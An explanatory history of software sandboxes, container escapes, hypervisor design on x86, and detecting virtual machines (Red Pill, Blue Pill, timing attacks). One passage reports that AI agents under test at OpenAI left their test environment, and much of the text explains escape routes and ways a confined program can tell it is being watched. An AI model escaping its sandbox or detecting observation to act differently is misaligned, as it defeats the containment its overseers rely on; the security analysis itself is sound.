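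Instructions on x86 processors vary in length, so the same bytes can mean something else if the processor starts reading partway through an instruction. Harmless instructions could therefore contain a forbidden one. To prevent this, Native Client required code to come in 32-byte blocks that no instruction crossed, and it forced every computed jump to land at the start of a block. This ensured that the checker examined the same instructions that the processor would execute. Hardware limits on memory segments confined the program's data. The scheme slowed a standard set of calculation-heavy programs by about 5%.

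In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google escaped from Native Client using rowhammer, a hardware fault in which repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in a neighbouring row. The flipped bits changed instructions that the checker had already approved, so the escape didn't depend on an error in the checker. Google made the checker reject an instruction that helped to trigger the fault, but this did not fix the fault in the memory chips.

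Google later retired Native Client in favor of WebAssembly, a form of bytecode that the main browsers have supported since 2017. A WebAssembly program can address only the block of memory it is given and can call only the outside functions that its host supplies. A compiler turns the bytecode into machine code, so the compiler is part of the trusted computing base.

In March 2023 the developers of Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly outside browsers, disclosed that its compiler could miscalculate an address. Wasmtime avoids checking every memory access by leaving a large empty region beyond each program's block of memory. The wrong address could fall past that region, in memory belonging to something else. The developers corrected the calculation. In this case the rules were sound, and a correct compiler would have kept the program inside its block.

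### Browsers split into processes

Google's engineers designed Chrome, released in 2008, on the assumption that confinement inside a process will sometimes fail. Chrome runs web pages in restricted processes that cannot open files directly and must send requests to a more privileged browser process. An attacker who takes over a page's process still has to get past the message system or the operating system's kernel. Chrome now also puts different websites in separate processes, partly because of Spectre, a speculative-execution leak.

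In March 2025 the security company Kaspersky detected attackers who had got past this boundary on Windows. An error in the message system let a restricted process obtain a reference to part of the privileged one and use it to run code there. Google corrected how the system handles such references. The weak point was a service that the confined program needed, as in IBM's study of VM/370.

### Containers and runC

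A Linux container can run almost any Linux program unchanged, which makes it far more useful to a business than a language sandbox. The kernel restricts what is visible inside the container, limits its memory and processor time, and can refuse certain system calls. On many systems, a small program called runC sets this up. Docker, the software that made containers popular after 2013, uses it by default.

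In February 2019 the maintainers of runC disclosed that a malicious container could overwrite runC's own program file on the host. The next time someone used runC, the host would run the attacker's version with full privileges. The attack was possible because programs inside a container could briefly access runC while it was entering the container. The maintainers fixed this by making runC run from a protected copy of itself.

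Similar flaws keep appearing. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) classes 13 of 16 published runC flaws as escapes. Three escapes that became public on a single day in November 2025 all involved the way runC prepares a container's files. runC does this on the host's kernel, so a program that interferes at the wrong moment may redirect the work to the host.

### One kernel for every tenant

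Even a flawless runC would leave the shared kernel open to attack. A system call runs kernel code at full privilege on arguments that the caller chooses, so each call is a possible route of attack. The kernel also enforces the boundaries between containers, so a program that takes over the kernel controls every container. The documentation of gVisor, a Google project that puts a second kernel between the program and the host kernel, describes a program confined by Linux's own features as "only one system call away from host compromise".

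Docker's default filter allows most of the 350 Linux system calls that a gVisor reference table lists for 64-bit x86 processors. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 361 call names that the filter always allows. Their count exceeds 350 because the filter also covers older calls used by 32-bit programs. An operator can write a tighter filter for one program, but the default has to work for nearly all programs.

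The same study counted flaws published in the two years to May 2026 and found about 3,500 in the Linux kernel and 11 across five programs that provide isolation, including runC. The comparison exaggerates the difference in risk, because a container can reach only some of the kernel's code. The counts also depend on how hard people look for flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov declined to rank one small hypervisor with no published flaws, because its developers had no public program of automated testing and the lack of reports might only mean that nobody had searched.

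### Copy Fail

A kernel flaw called Copy Fail became public on 29 April 2026. Linux keeps the contents of recently used files in memory, in a page cache that all containers on a host share. A 2017 change meant to speed up the kernel's cryptographic code made that code write its output into the memory that held its input. This let an unprivileged program alter the cached copy of any file it could read (Microsoft, 2026). The file on disk stayed the same, but other programs received the altered version. An attacker could use this to gain full privileges. Docker (2026) warned that the changes were visible to the host and to every container using the same file.

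The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) credits a researcher at the security company Theori with finding the flaw, using AI-assisted analysis. According to UCLA (2026), kernel developers received the report on 23 March and had a fix on 1 April. Nearly every Linux distribution since 2017 had the flaw. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May, citing evidence of attacks. Microsoft had so far seen only limited exploitation, most of it testing with the published demonstration code.

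A fix in the kernel's source does not protect a machine until a distributor packages it and an operator installs it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) also told operators to reboot, which interrupts every container on the machine. On 27 May, eight weeks after the original fix, Docker wrote that Ubuntu still had no kernel patch.

In the meantime, Docker first tried to protect containers by blocking two system calls that led to the faulty code, the usual one and an older one. Blocking the older call broke networking for many 32-bit programs. The next release allowed that call again and relied on a check inside the kernel that both calls pass through, but the check works only on hosts with the right security module switched on.

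Copy Fail was one of many such flaws that year. By early July the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* listed nine, all with public demonstration code, and marked two as exploited. In September CISA listed three more Linux kernel flaws as exploited (Arghire, 2026, *Organizations Warned of 3 Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*). The same month, a security firm published code that used another kernel flaw to go from an ordinary container to full control of the host. Kernel developers had fixed that flaw 47 days earlier, on 6 August, but Ubuntu had not yet shipped the fix (Whittaker, 2026, *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives*). Nobody had confirmed a real attack using the flaw.

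### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor starts and stops like a container, but the program inside it talks to a separate kernel called the Sentry. The Sentry runs on the host as an ordinary program, and its developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. It intercepts each system call and answers it with its own code, without ever passing the call straight through to the host.

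When a program requests its own process number, the Sentry returns it from its own table without calling the host's kernel. Other requests need the host. If one program is waiting for data from another, the Sentry may have the host pause the waiting program, but the Sentry chooses the host call and its arguments. A slightly more privileged helper process handles file access.

gVisor fully or partly supports 274 of the 350 Linux system calls. The number of calls the Sentry itself may make matters more for the host, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured it at 84. They also tested for 14 kernel features that past attacks had used. Five were reachable from gVisor, and 11 from a product based on ordinary containers. An attacker who takes over the Sentry still needs a second flaw, in the part of the host's kernel that those 84 calls can reach.

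Researchers disagree about how gVisor's isolation compares with a virtual machine's. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates it as weaker because gVisor relies on the host's operating system. gVisor's *Security Model* points out that hypervisors often rely on the host too, sometimes through device-emulation code that is more complicated than a system call. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that none of the three gVisor flaws published in their two-year period allowed an escape, but three flaws are too few to show which isolates better.

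gVisor does less to prevent leakage. Its developers leave leaks through the processor to the host and the hardware. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) adds that two gVisor sandboxes started from the same set of files may share the host's copies, so that one can learn from timing what the other has used. Lampson's example of file locks has a modern counterpart as well. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) uses locks inside the kernel as a measure of isolation, on the grounds that workloads which rarely need the same lock share little data. Its comparison of containers, gVisor and virtual machines shows that all of them share the hardware.

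### What stronger isolation costs

Weaker sandboxes remain in use because they are fast and small. In 2019 the cloud company Fastly reported that its WebAssembly system could start a program in under 50 microseconds with a few kilobytes of extra memory. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports 125 milliseconds and less than 5 megabytes, not counting the guest's own memory, for a hypervisor that Amazon designed to be small. That is excellent for a virtual machine, but it is still 2,500 times slower to start than Fastly's system. The difference would matter for a service that runs a few lines of code for each visitor to a website.

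gVisor's costs come later, while the program runs. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and opening a file took 216 times as long. gVisor has since changed how it intercepts calls and opens files, so these figures are probably out of date. The pattern still makes sense, because a program that mostly calculates seldom calls the Sentry, while one that opens thousands of small files calls it constantly.

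A virtual machine also needs memory for its own kernel, and operators usually reserve it in advance. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, the default guests of three products had about 0.5 to 19 gigabytes. gVisor can take memory from the host and give it back as a program's needs change.

All five products in that study run code written by AI systems, so the operator may not know beforehand what the code will do. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test at OpenAI had left their test environment in July. The study's one container-based product ran its containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's default filter. Programs inside them could also read ten kinds of identifying information about the host, including the serial numbers of its disks. Two of the three products based on small virtual machines revealed no such information.

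## 1999 to 2006: why x86 processors were hard to virtualise

Virtual machines had largely fallen out of use by the time the web created demand for sandboxes. Rosenblum and Garfinkel write that capable operating systems and cheap hardware made them unnecessary in the 1980s. Their revival began at Stanford University with Disco, a hypervisor that ran several ordinary operating systems on one large multiprocessor computer. Members of the Disco team founded VMware, which launched a hypervisor for personal computers in 1999.

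Personal computers ran on x86 processors, which Intel introduced and AMD also makes. Agesen, Garthwaite and other VMware engineers recall in *The Evolution of an x86 Virtual Machine Monitor* that most people in the field thought virtual machines on x86 were impossible, or at best impractical. The obstacle was a group of sensitive instructions that do not trap, which violates Popek and Goldberg's condition.

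### Seventeen instructions that do not trap

The list of these instructions comes from Robin's (1999) master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Analyzing the Intel Pentium's Capability to Support a Secure Virtual Machine Monitor*. Steven Lipner, who had written about virtual time and confinement in 1975, was its second reader. Robin and the thesis supervisor, Cynthia Irvine, published the analysis as a paper in 2000.

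Robin and Irvine went through all of the Pentium's documented instructions, about 250 in total. They counted an instruction as sensitive if it reads or changes the processor's mode or the machine's state, uses a sensitive register such as the clock, refers to the system that protects and translates memory, or performs input or output. Seventeen of the sensitive instructions do not trap when a program issues them without privilege. Six of the 17 read or change sensitive registers, and eleven refer to the protection system. (The paper describes the same fault in MOV, which copies data, but leaves the total at 17.)

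Several of the 17 are everyday instructions. PUSH, for example, saves a value for later use, and it can save a register that holds the current privilege level in two of its bits. An operating system's kernel is designed to run in ring 0. If a guest kernel saves this register and checks the saved value, it will detect that it is running in ring 3 and may halt.

### POPF and the interrupt flag

POPF loads the processor's flags from memory. Some flags describe the result of the last arithmetic operation, such as whether it was zero. Another, the interrupt flag, controls whether devices may interrupt the processor. At full privilege, POPF loads both kinds. In an ordinary program, it loads the arithmetic flags and leaves the interrupt flag unchanged, without raising an error. This is reasonable for applications, which should not be able to turn off interrupts.

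Under a trap-and-emulate hypervisor, a guest kernel also runs without full privilege, so POPF treats it like an application:

1. The kernel is about to update a list that its interrupt handler also uses, so it needs interrupts off until the update is complete.
2. It issues POPF with the interrupt flag set to 0.
3. The processor loads the arithmetic flags, ignores the change to the interrupt flag, and goes on to the next instruction without a trap.
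4. The hypervisor has no sign that anything happened, so its record of the guest still shows interrupts as on.
5. A virtual device has data ready. The hypervisor delivers an interrupt, and the handler starts work on a half-updated list.

From the third step on, the guest kernel's code relies on incorrect information about the guest's state. The guest may crash or corrupt its data, although it would have run correctly on a real machine.

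### SIDT and the interrupt table

The SIDT instruction reads the location of the interrupt descriptor table, which specifies the code the processor runs when an interrupt or an error occurs. The processor keeps this location in a single register, which a program needs full privilege to change but not to read.

When a guest kernel starts, it builds its own table and tries to load the table's address into the register. This attempt traps, so the hypervisor can record the guest's value and keep its own in the real register. Suppose the guest's table is at address 1,000 and the hypervisor's is at 9,000. If the guest kernel later issues SIDT, the processor returns 9,000 without a trap, whereas a real machine would have returned 1,000. A kernel that uses that address to find its table will look in the wrong place.

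The answer also shows that some other software controls the processor, and programs later used this to detect virtual machines. Robin and Irvine add that a guest might see a value belonging to another guest's operating system.

### A processor for one operating system

Intel made the Pentium, in Robin and Irvine's words, "to be configured and used by only one operating system". Such a machine needs only one interrupt table, and letting programs read the table's location does no obvious harm because there is no second kernel that could be misled by the result. Agesen and colleagues trace the x86 line to a 1970 chip first used in a calculator, and note that modern x86 processors can still run very old code directly.

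The fault then remained because Intel's processors had to stay compatible with older software. One of the 17 instructions, SMSW, exists only to support programs written for Intel's 286 processor. Robin and Irvine suggested that Intel could make all 17 privileged, but existing operating systems might have trouble if these instructions began to trap. They also suggested a new instruction that would let an operating system specify which others should trap. Older systems would never use it, so they would run as before.

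Intel and AMD did not change their processors for several years, and hypervisor designers had to work with the chips people already owned.

### VMware's translator

A software interpreter avoids the problem because it handles all instructions the same way, so the 17 instructions would pose no difficulty for a perfect simulation. But interpretation is slow. Adams and Agesen estimate in *A Comparison of Software and Hardware Techniques for x86 Virtualization* that an interpreter may execute hundreds of real instructions for each guest instruction.

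VMware used binary translation, which gives the hypervisor the same control with much less overhead. Before any of the guest kernel's code runs, the translator reads a short piece of it, at most 12 instructions, and writes a safe version into a separate area of memory. The processor executes only the safe version. When the processor reaches code that hasn't been translated, the translator runs again.

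The translator copies most instructions into the safe version unchanged and replaces the sensitive ones. It replaces CLI, which turns interrupts off, with an instruction that clears the interrupt flag in the hypervisor's record of the guest. Applications need no translation, because even without a hypervisor, POPF leaves the interrupt flag unchanged when an application runs it. They run directly on the processor, and the overhead is modest because most programs spend most of their time outside the kernel.

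Starting Windows XP and shutting it down required nearly a million translations, according to Agesen and colleagues. At three microseconds each, they took about three seconds out of a minute. Some translated code ran faster than the original, such as the replacement for the CLI instruction, which took only a handful of processor cycles on a Pentium 4 instead of 60.

The translated kernel code shares a range of addresses with the hypervisor. To keep the guest from reading or writing the hypervisor's part, VMware used segment limits, an old x86 feature that makes the processor raise a fault when a program uses an address beyond a set limit. In 2003 AMD left this feature out of its new 64-bit mode because modern operating systems hardly used it. AMD later restored it, partly to make 64-bit virtual machines possible, but Intel never did.

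Adams and Agesen, who also worked at VMware, ran their measurements with 64-bit guests on an Intel chip and warned that the software hypervisor failed Popek and Goldberg's safety requirement on that chip. The guests ran correctly, so the hypervisor satisfied the equivalence requirement, but it did not provide isolation because it lacked the segment limits that usually protect it from guests.

Binary translation added the translator to the trusted computing base. The translator has to handle every x86 instruction in every mode, including code that deliberately does something odd. VMware also wrote a complete interpreter for the most awkward cases. VMware's desktop products also relied on the host's operating system, for example to pass on network traffic. Robin and Irvine tried one such product with a Windows guest on a Linux host. The host stored the guest's whole disk as a single file of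 about 300 megabytes, and an ordinary Linux search command found a sensitive phrase in it within seconds.

Robin and Irvine concluded that nobody should use the hypervisors then available for x86 to enforce critical security policies. They also thought that any attempt to build a highly secure hypervisor on an unmodified Pentium would probably fail, because it would have to check every instruction before it ran. They had to make assumptions about how the commercial products worked, and the scheme they described in most detail came from a different project, FreeMWare. Although VMware's hypervisor turned out to be fairly small, at a few hundred kilobytes without the operating system beneath it, nobody had proved that its translator was correct.

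### Xen's modified guests

The developers of Xen, a hypervisor from the University of Cambridge, instead edited the guest operating system's source code so that its kernel would work with the hypervisor and no longer depend on instructions like POPF. This method is called paravirtualization, a term from the earlier Denali project. It is fast and needs no changes to applications. Its main drawback, as Neiger, Santoni and colleagues (2006) point out in *Intel® Virtualization Technology*, is that such a hypervisor can run only the operating systems its developers have modified. Windows was difficult to support because Microsoft did not publish its source code.

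The idea was partly old. Digital had written special device drivers for guests on its VAX security kernel, and *Performance and Security Lessons Learned from Virtualizing the Alpha Processor* (Karger, 2006) identifies direct calls to a hypervisor in an IBM system of 1971. IBM used these calls to speed up input and output, whereas Xen needed them to run guests at all.

Paravirtualization replaces the translator in the trusted computing base with code that answers the guests' requests. This code runs at high privilege on arguments the guest chooses, much as a kernel does when it answers system calls. The modifications to the guest don't need to be trustworthy. If an attacker takes over a guest and puts POPF back into its kernel, the processor still ignores the change to the interrupt flag, and only that guest is affected.

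### Intel's and AMD's extensions

Intel shipped processors with its extension, VT-x, in 2005, and AMD followed with AMD-V in 2006. Both add a guest mode that has all four rings, so a guest kernel can run in ring 0, the ring it was written for. The hypervisor runs outside this mode, so its protection no longer depends on which ring the guest is in.

The hypervisor describes each guest's processor in a control structure in memory. When the hypervisor starts a guest, the processor loads the guest's registers from this structure, including the locations of its page table and interrupt table. The guest then runs directly on the processor until it does something the hypervisor has set the processor to intercept. In the switch that follows, called an exit, the processor saves the guest's registers, loads the hypervisor's, records the reason for the exit and returns control to the hypervisor.

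Both examples now work. SIDT returns the location of the guest's own table because the register holds that value while the guest runs. POPF changes the guest's own copy of the flags, and the hypervisor keeps control of real interrupts. POPF doesn't need an exit, which matters because kernels use it very often. If the guest has interrupts off when the hypervisor has one to deliver, the hypervisor can request an exit as soon as the guest turns them back on.

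According to Neiger and colleagues at Intel, a central aim of Intel's extension was to simplify hypervisors by making translators and modified guests unnecessary. The extension was slower than binary translation in one test by Adams and Agesen, who ran a program that created and destroyed 40,000 processes. It took 6 seconds on the real machine, 37 seconds with binary translation and 106 seconds with the extension. Creating processes caused a great many trips from guest to hypervisor and back, and each trip took over 4,000 cycles on that chip. Later processors reduced this to several hundred cycles.

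The extensions let a hypervisor work without a translator, but it still needs code for virtual devices and interrupts. The trusted computing base now also includes the processor's machinery for entering and leaving guest mode. Karger, who had helped to design both of Digital's virtual machine architectures, thought Intel's design was more complicated than necessary and warned that microcode can have security flaws too. The microcode of one VAX model was larger and more complex than Digital's entire security kernel, and the Orange Book did not require anyone to evaluate that microcode.

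### How the VAX and Alpha dealt with the same fault

Digital had faced this problem on the VAX more than 20 years before VT-x. Hall and Robinson's *Virtualizing the VAX Architecture* identifies four such instructions. One read the processor's status, two switched between privilege levels, and one tested whether a program could access a page of memory. Making them all privileged would have met Popek and Goldberg's condition, but existing operating systems used them in code that ran without privilege. Digital instead changed the microcode to use a bit that showed whether a virtual machine was running, an idea close to Intel's later guest mode.

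Several of Digital's processor groups nevertheless refused to put these changes into their chips. When the company designed its next processor family, Alpha, Karger and colleagues built support for virtual machines into the rules that every Alpha chip had to follow. Each sensitive instruction had to call a short routine written in PALcode, which was ordinary Alpha code with a few extra instructions. A hypervisor could supply its own versions of these routines. Security evaluators could also read PALcode far more easily than VAX microcode.

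Alpha's designers also dealt with a weakness that most manuals didn't address. Some operations, such as dividing by zero, have no defined answer, and the VAX manual allowed the processor to return anything. Karger points out that a VAX could therefore have returned another program's encryption key that happened to be in an internal register, and still have followed its specification. Alpha's rules prohibited unpredictable results from depending on data the program had no right to read.

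In theory, Alpha was a better base for isolation than x86. This was little tested in practice, because Digital had cancelled its hypervisor project and the only Alpha hypervisor Karger mentions was a special-purpose one from HP Labs. Alpha was out of production by 2006.

### Shadow page tables

Like the 17 instructions, the hypervisor's translated copy of the guest's page table, known as a shadow page table, added a lot of overhead. This table determined which real memory the guest could reach, so an error in it could give the guest access to the hypervisor's memory or another guest's.

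The guest can change its own page table at any time with an ordinary write to memory, which leaves the copy out of date. Trapping sensitive instructions does not catch this, because a write to memory is not one of them. VMware's hypervisor therefore marked the guest's page tables as read-only. When the guest tried to write to one, the processor raised a fault, and the hypervisor made the change for the guest and updated the copy.

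All this took time. If a hypervisor tracks the guest's tables less closely, more entries will be missing when the guest needs them, while copying everything in advance slows switching from one program to another. Agesen and colleagues write that the best balance was very difficult to find and varied by workload.

### Nested paging

AMD and Intel removed most of this work in 2007 and 2008 with nested paging, which adds a second stage of address translation like the one in RISC-V's hypervisor extension. The guest can edit its own page tables freely because the hypervisor's tables still translate every address they produce.

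The price is a longer search when the processor has no recent translation to reuse. If the guest's tables have *n* levels and the hypervisor's have *m*, the processor must translate the location of each guest table before reading it, which takes *m* + 1 reads per level. It then needs *m* more for the final address. The total is

*n*(*m* + 1) + *m* reads.

When the guest's page tables and the hypervisor's each have four levels, a full lookup takes 24 reads, compared with four on a machine without a hypervisor. Processors avoid most of these reads by storing the results of earlier steps. In VMware's experience, nested paging was usually faster than shadow page tables, and it made the hypervisor's job much simpler.

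### A hypervisor inside a guest

Shadow page tables remained in use, partly because people began to run hypervisors inside guests, which is called nested virtualization. VMware's engineers used it to debug their own products. Windows 7 came with a feature that ran older programs in a virtual machine, so a Windows 7 guest needed nested virtualization to use that feature.

A hypervisor based on binary translation can run inside a guest fairly easily, because the processor runs it like any other program. One that relies on VT-x is harder to nest. The inner hypervisor tries to start its guest with the processor's special instruction, which causes an exit to the outer hypervisor. The outer hypervisor must read the inner one's control structure, combine those settings with its own limits, and start the inner guest itself. When the inner guest exits, the outer hypervisor must decide which of the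 two hypervisors should handle the event.

Memory addresses now go through three stages of translation, from the inner guest to the outer guest to the real machine, but the processor handles only two. The outer hypervisor can combine two of the stages into one table, but it must then keep that table in step with tables that a guest controls, as with shadow page tables.

Intel's design also makes nested virtualization slow. A hypervisor must use special instructions to access Intel's control structure, and each use by an inner hypervisor can cause an exit to the outer one. Agesen and colleagues found that these instructions ran about 100 times slower in an inner hypervisor than on a real machine. AMD's control structure is ordinary memory, so it does not have this problem. Digital left nested virtualization out of its VAX kernel to keep the kernel simple, and the flaws researchers have since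 found in nested virtualization code suggest this was wise.

### How far x86 was to blame

The 17 instructions are weak evidence that the x86 processor's design makes virtual machines insecure. POPF breaks equivalence, but only because the processor prevents the guest from changing the real interrupt flag, as resource control requires. SIDT reveals an address in the hypervisor's memory but does not let the guest read or write there. Neither instruction lets a guest escape without some other flaw.

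The better argument is that the design made hypervisors complicated, and complicated software has more errors. The translator is one example. Another is that x86 page tables do not distinguish between rings 0, 1 and 2. 64-bit mode also lacked segment limits, so a hypervisor without VT-x had to run the guest's kernel and applications in the same ring. As Neiger and colleagues note, the guest's kernel then had no protection from its own applications. This was a loss of security, though inside the guest.

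Robin and Irvine's list of security problems in the products of 2000 suggests that other things were more important than the 17 instructions that did not trap. Two guests could exchange files through a shared floppy drive or network folder, users could copy and paste between virtual machines, and a guest's printer output could end up in a file on the host. All of these problems would have remained even if Intel had made the instructions trap. Robin and Irvine also point out that several systems with high US government security ratings, two of them at A1, used Intel's x86 processors. Those systems were not hypervisors, and they benefited from the processor's four rings and its segments.

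Ernie (2026), in the newsletter Tedium, connects the failure to x86's large and complicated instruction set. The VAX fits that explanation, but IBM's mainframes also have complicated instruction sets and have supported virtual machines since the 1960s. PowerPC has a simpler instruction set, yet Karger lists it and Intel's Itanium among the processors that originally failed the requirement. IBM's POWER5 had sensitive instructions that did not trap, so its hypervisor depended on modified guests. Sun's SPARC processors had a different weakness, because the registers that track procedure calls could become a covert channel between guests unless the hypervisor hid their values.

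The processors that were easiest to virtualise were mostly those whose makers had designed them with virtual machines in mind. Intel and AMD added extensions for virtual machines in 2005 and 2006. Escapes continued on processors with these extensions, where the 17 instructions no longer caused trouble.

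## 2004 to 2009: whether a guest can tell that it is in a virtual machine

In November 2004, a year before Intel shipped VT-x, the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska posted a few lines of code that a program could use to detect whether it was running in a virtual machine. She called it Red Pill, after the pill the hero of *The Matrix* takes to learn that his world is a simulation.

Both attackers and defenders wanted such tests. Analysts run suspected malware in virtual machines to see what it does, but malware that detects the virtual machine can behave harmlessly until they stop watching, so analysts would like a hypervisor that no guest can detect. The owner of an ordinary computer would like to be able to detect a hypervisor, in case an attacker has installed one underneath the operating system.

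### Red Pill

The test that Rutkowska (2004) sent to a mailing list in *The Red Pill* relies on SIDT, an instruction that returns the address of the processor's interrupt table without causing a trap. Hypervisors of the time kept their own table at an address where an ordinary operating system would not put one. Polazzo (2004), in *VMWare Detection?*, quotes Rutkowska as claiming that the trick worked on any hypervisor running on a Pentium and admitting that other people had found it first.

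The claim was too strong. Quist and Smith considered the test effective on a computer with one processor but found various problems with it. On a computer with several processors, each has its own interrupt table, so the address varies even without a hypervisor. VT-x and AMD-V later fixed SIDT, which removed the basis of the test. Rutkowska confirmed in Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview* that the original Red Pill could not detect a hypervisor that used these extensions.

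A guest might still be able to detect such a hypervisor by other means. Keir (2009), in *Re: VMM detection*, told fellow Xen developers that hardware support handled the 17 problem instructions "undetectably", but that detection would probably always be trivial for a guest's kernel and that it would be harder for an application.

### SubVirt

*SubVirt* (King, Chen and colleagues, 2006) described malware that installs a hypervisor beneath a computer's existing operating system. The next time the computer starts, the operating system runs as a guest. The attacker's programs run outside the guest, so antivirus software inside it cannot see their files or processes. The hypervisor can monitor every keystroke and network message.

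The attacker needs full control of the operating system before installing anything, and uses the hypervisor to keep and conceal that control, so the attack is not an escape.

The group built two prototypes from commercial hypervisors, one for Linux and one for Windows. The hypervisor and the attacker's own operating system used about 3% of the computer's memory and about 230 to 250 megabytes of disk space. Most people would have noticed little once the computer was running, but restarting took 74 seconds instead of 53 on the Linux machine and 54 instead of 23 on the Windows machine.

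King and colleagues also made one prototype return a false answer to Red Pill. This worked because the hypervisor recognized that particular program, and doing the same for every program would have slowed the guest. Their prototypes had other weaknesses. They presented unfamiliar virtual devices to the guest, and the hypervisor used processor time, memory and disk space that the guest would otherwise have had.

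They thought the best way to find such a hypervisor was to check from beneath it, for example by starting the computer from a CD. They advised unplugging the computer first, because the hypervisor can fake a shutdown and stay in control.

### Blue Pill

That summer, Rutkowska presented Blue Pill, a more elegant version that used AMD's new extension to move a running operating system into a virtual machine without a restart. It intercepted only a few events and let the guest use the real devices directly, so the guest saw the same hardware as before. It also left no trace on the disk, so it did not survive a restart.

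Naraine (2006), in *Blue Pill Prototype Creates 100% Undetectable Malware*, reported the strongest version of the claim. Rutkowska (2006) was more careful in the conference slides, *Subverting Vista Kernel For Fun And Profit*, writing that Blue Pill "should be undetectable in any practical way (when fully implemented)". Blue Pill was supposed to stay hidden even from someone who had its code, a standard taken from cryptography, where a good cipher stays secure even if everyone knows how it works.

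The prototype fell far short of that. Rutkowska had not yet built the version meant to withstand publication of its code, and the slides list faking the guest's clocks as future work.

Other researchers publicly challenged Rutkowska to infect one of their computers with Blue Pill and let them find it. *The Purple Pill?* (2007), a post on the Errata Security blog, notes that Rutkowska had by then conceded that a laboratory could detect Blue Pill, and claimed only that vendors would be unable to ship a product that did. Rutkowska and Tereshkin's slides from August 2007, *IsGameOver() Anyone?*, begin their discussion of detection with the words "Nothing is 100% undetectable".

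They also distinguished between finding a hypervisor and finding a malicious one. Any sign of a hypervisor is alarming on a computer that should not have one, but on a rented cloud server it is not evidence of an attack, so the owner has to find out which hypervisor it is.

### Compatible but not indistinguishable

Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues gave the fullest answer to these claims in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* (May 2007). They worked at Stanford, VMware, XenSource and Carnegie Mellon, and knew commercial hypervisors well. They argued that people believed in undetectable hypervisors because they confused compatibility with transparency. A hypervisor is compatible if software written for the real machine runs correctly on it. It is transparent, in their terms, if a determined program cannot tell it from the real machine. Customers pay for compatibility and speed, and designers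 willingly give up transparency to get them.

Some of the differences between a virtual machine and a real one are in the processor. VT-x and AMD-V removed many of the old differences in how instructions behave but left others. Some hypervisors also deliberately add features that no real processor has, as Xen did for its modified guests.

Virtual devices differ even more. VMware's hypervisor always imitated the same Intel chipset, whatever the real machine contained. A virtual machine could therefore have two AMD Opteron processors and 8 gigabytes of memory on an Intel circuit board from the 1990s. Operating systems ran on this implausible hardware without difficulty. Imitating a plausible range of modern devices would take continual work, and every mistake in an imitation would be a new clue. Giving the guest the real devices, as Blue Pill did, avoids the problem for one guest but makes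 the devices hard to share among several.

Shared resources are harder to disguise. A processor keeps its most recent address translations in a small cache. If the hypervisor runs and uses some of that space, fewer of the guest's translations remain, and the guest can measure the loss. The hypervisor could hide this by simulating the cache in software, but the data and instruction caches pose the same problem. It would eventually have to simulate every memory access, which would make the guest extremely slow.

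A guest may also be able to detect a virtual machine by timing its operations, some of which run slower than on real hardware and some faster. Reading a register on a real device might take 100 processor cycles, while reading the hypervisor's imitation of it may take only one if the imitation is in the processor's cache. The variation between readings can also differ. Making the hypervisor faster does not fix either discrepancy.

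### The price of hiding

A hypervisor can try to hide delays by slowing the guest's clocks, but the guest may be able to detect them without a clock, by running two activities side by side and seeing which finishes first. To pass every such comparison, the hypervisor must give each operation the right duration relative to all the others. Garfinkel and colleagues concluded that this amounts to simulating the whole computer cycle by cycle.

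They estimated that a program takes about ten times as long to run in a simulator that reproduces a computer's logical behaviour, and about 25,000 times as long in one that also reproduces its timing exactly. At the second rate, one second of the guest's work takes nearly seven hours.

Speed and concealment also conflict in ordinary hypervisors. Designers make common operations fast and accept that rare ones will be slow. VMware's translator, for example, worked well because most programs seldom change their own code. A program that deliberately performs rare operations can make the hypervisor slow down abruptly in ways a real machine would not.

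Garfinkel and colleagues assumed that the hypervisor does not tamper with the program trying to detect it, although a hypervisor can rewrite anything in the guest's memory, including the result of a test. They reasoned that a hypervisor can only sabotage a test it recognizes. That is fair for a new test, but a widely sold detection product would not stay new for long, which gives some support to Rutkowska's narrower claim.

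### The independent clock

*Blue Pill detection* (2006), a post on Rutkowska's blog, reports that one instruction Blue Pill had to intercept took about 90 ticks of the processor's counter on a clean machine and about 2,100 under Blue Pill. On a processor running at two billion ticks a second, the difference is about a microsecond.

Suppose each trap adds one microsecond, and a guest repeats the operation a million times. The work takes about 0.05 seconds on the real machine and 1.05 seconds in the virtual one. The hypervisor can subtract a microsecond from the guest's clock after every trap, so that it also shows 0.05 seconds, but the extra second has still passed in the outside world.

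An outside clock does not have to be precise. If each trap adds a delay *d*, the guest repeats the operation *N* times, and the outside clock may be wrong by *e*, the total delay is larger than the clock's error when

*N* × *d* > *e*.

Rutkowska and Tereshkin put the resolution of network time at about 10 milliseconds, which they called very poor. If *d* is one microsecond, 10,000 repetitions add up to a delay of 10 milliseconds, and a million add up to one second, 100 times the resolution. The hypervisor could let the guest's clock catch up later, but then some other work would seem to take a second too long.

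King and colleagues suggested using the user's wristwatch as an outside clock. A clock on the network is more convenient, but its signal passes through the hypervisor, which can alter it. Rutkowska therefore thought that a company would need its own time servers with encrypted messages. But Rutkowska and Tereshkin accepted that a hypervisor has no general method for falsifying outside clocks and can only attack particular ones.

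Blocking the official time service does not help much either. Garfinkel and colleagues point out that almost any communication from outside can serve as a clock, including the intervals between ordinary network messages. Lipner's virtual time, which was meant to stop leaks, had the same problem in 1975. The more carefully a hypervisor imitates the hardware, the more real time it uses, and the further the guest's clock falls behind the outside one. A cycle-by-cycle simulator would therefore be the easiest to detect over a network, but it would be much safer from detection with no outside connection, as in a closed simulated world.

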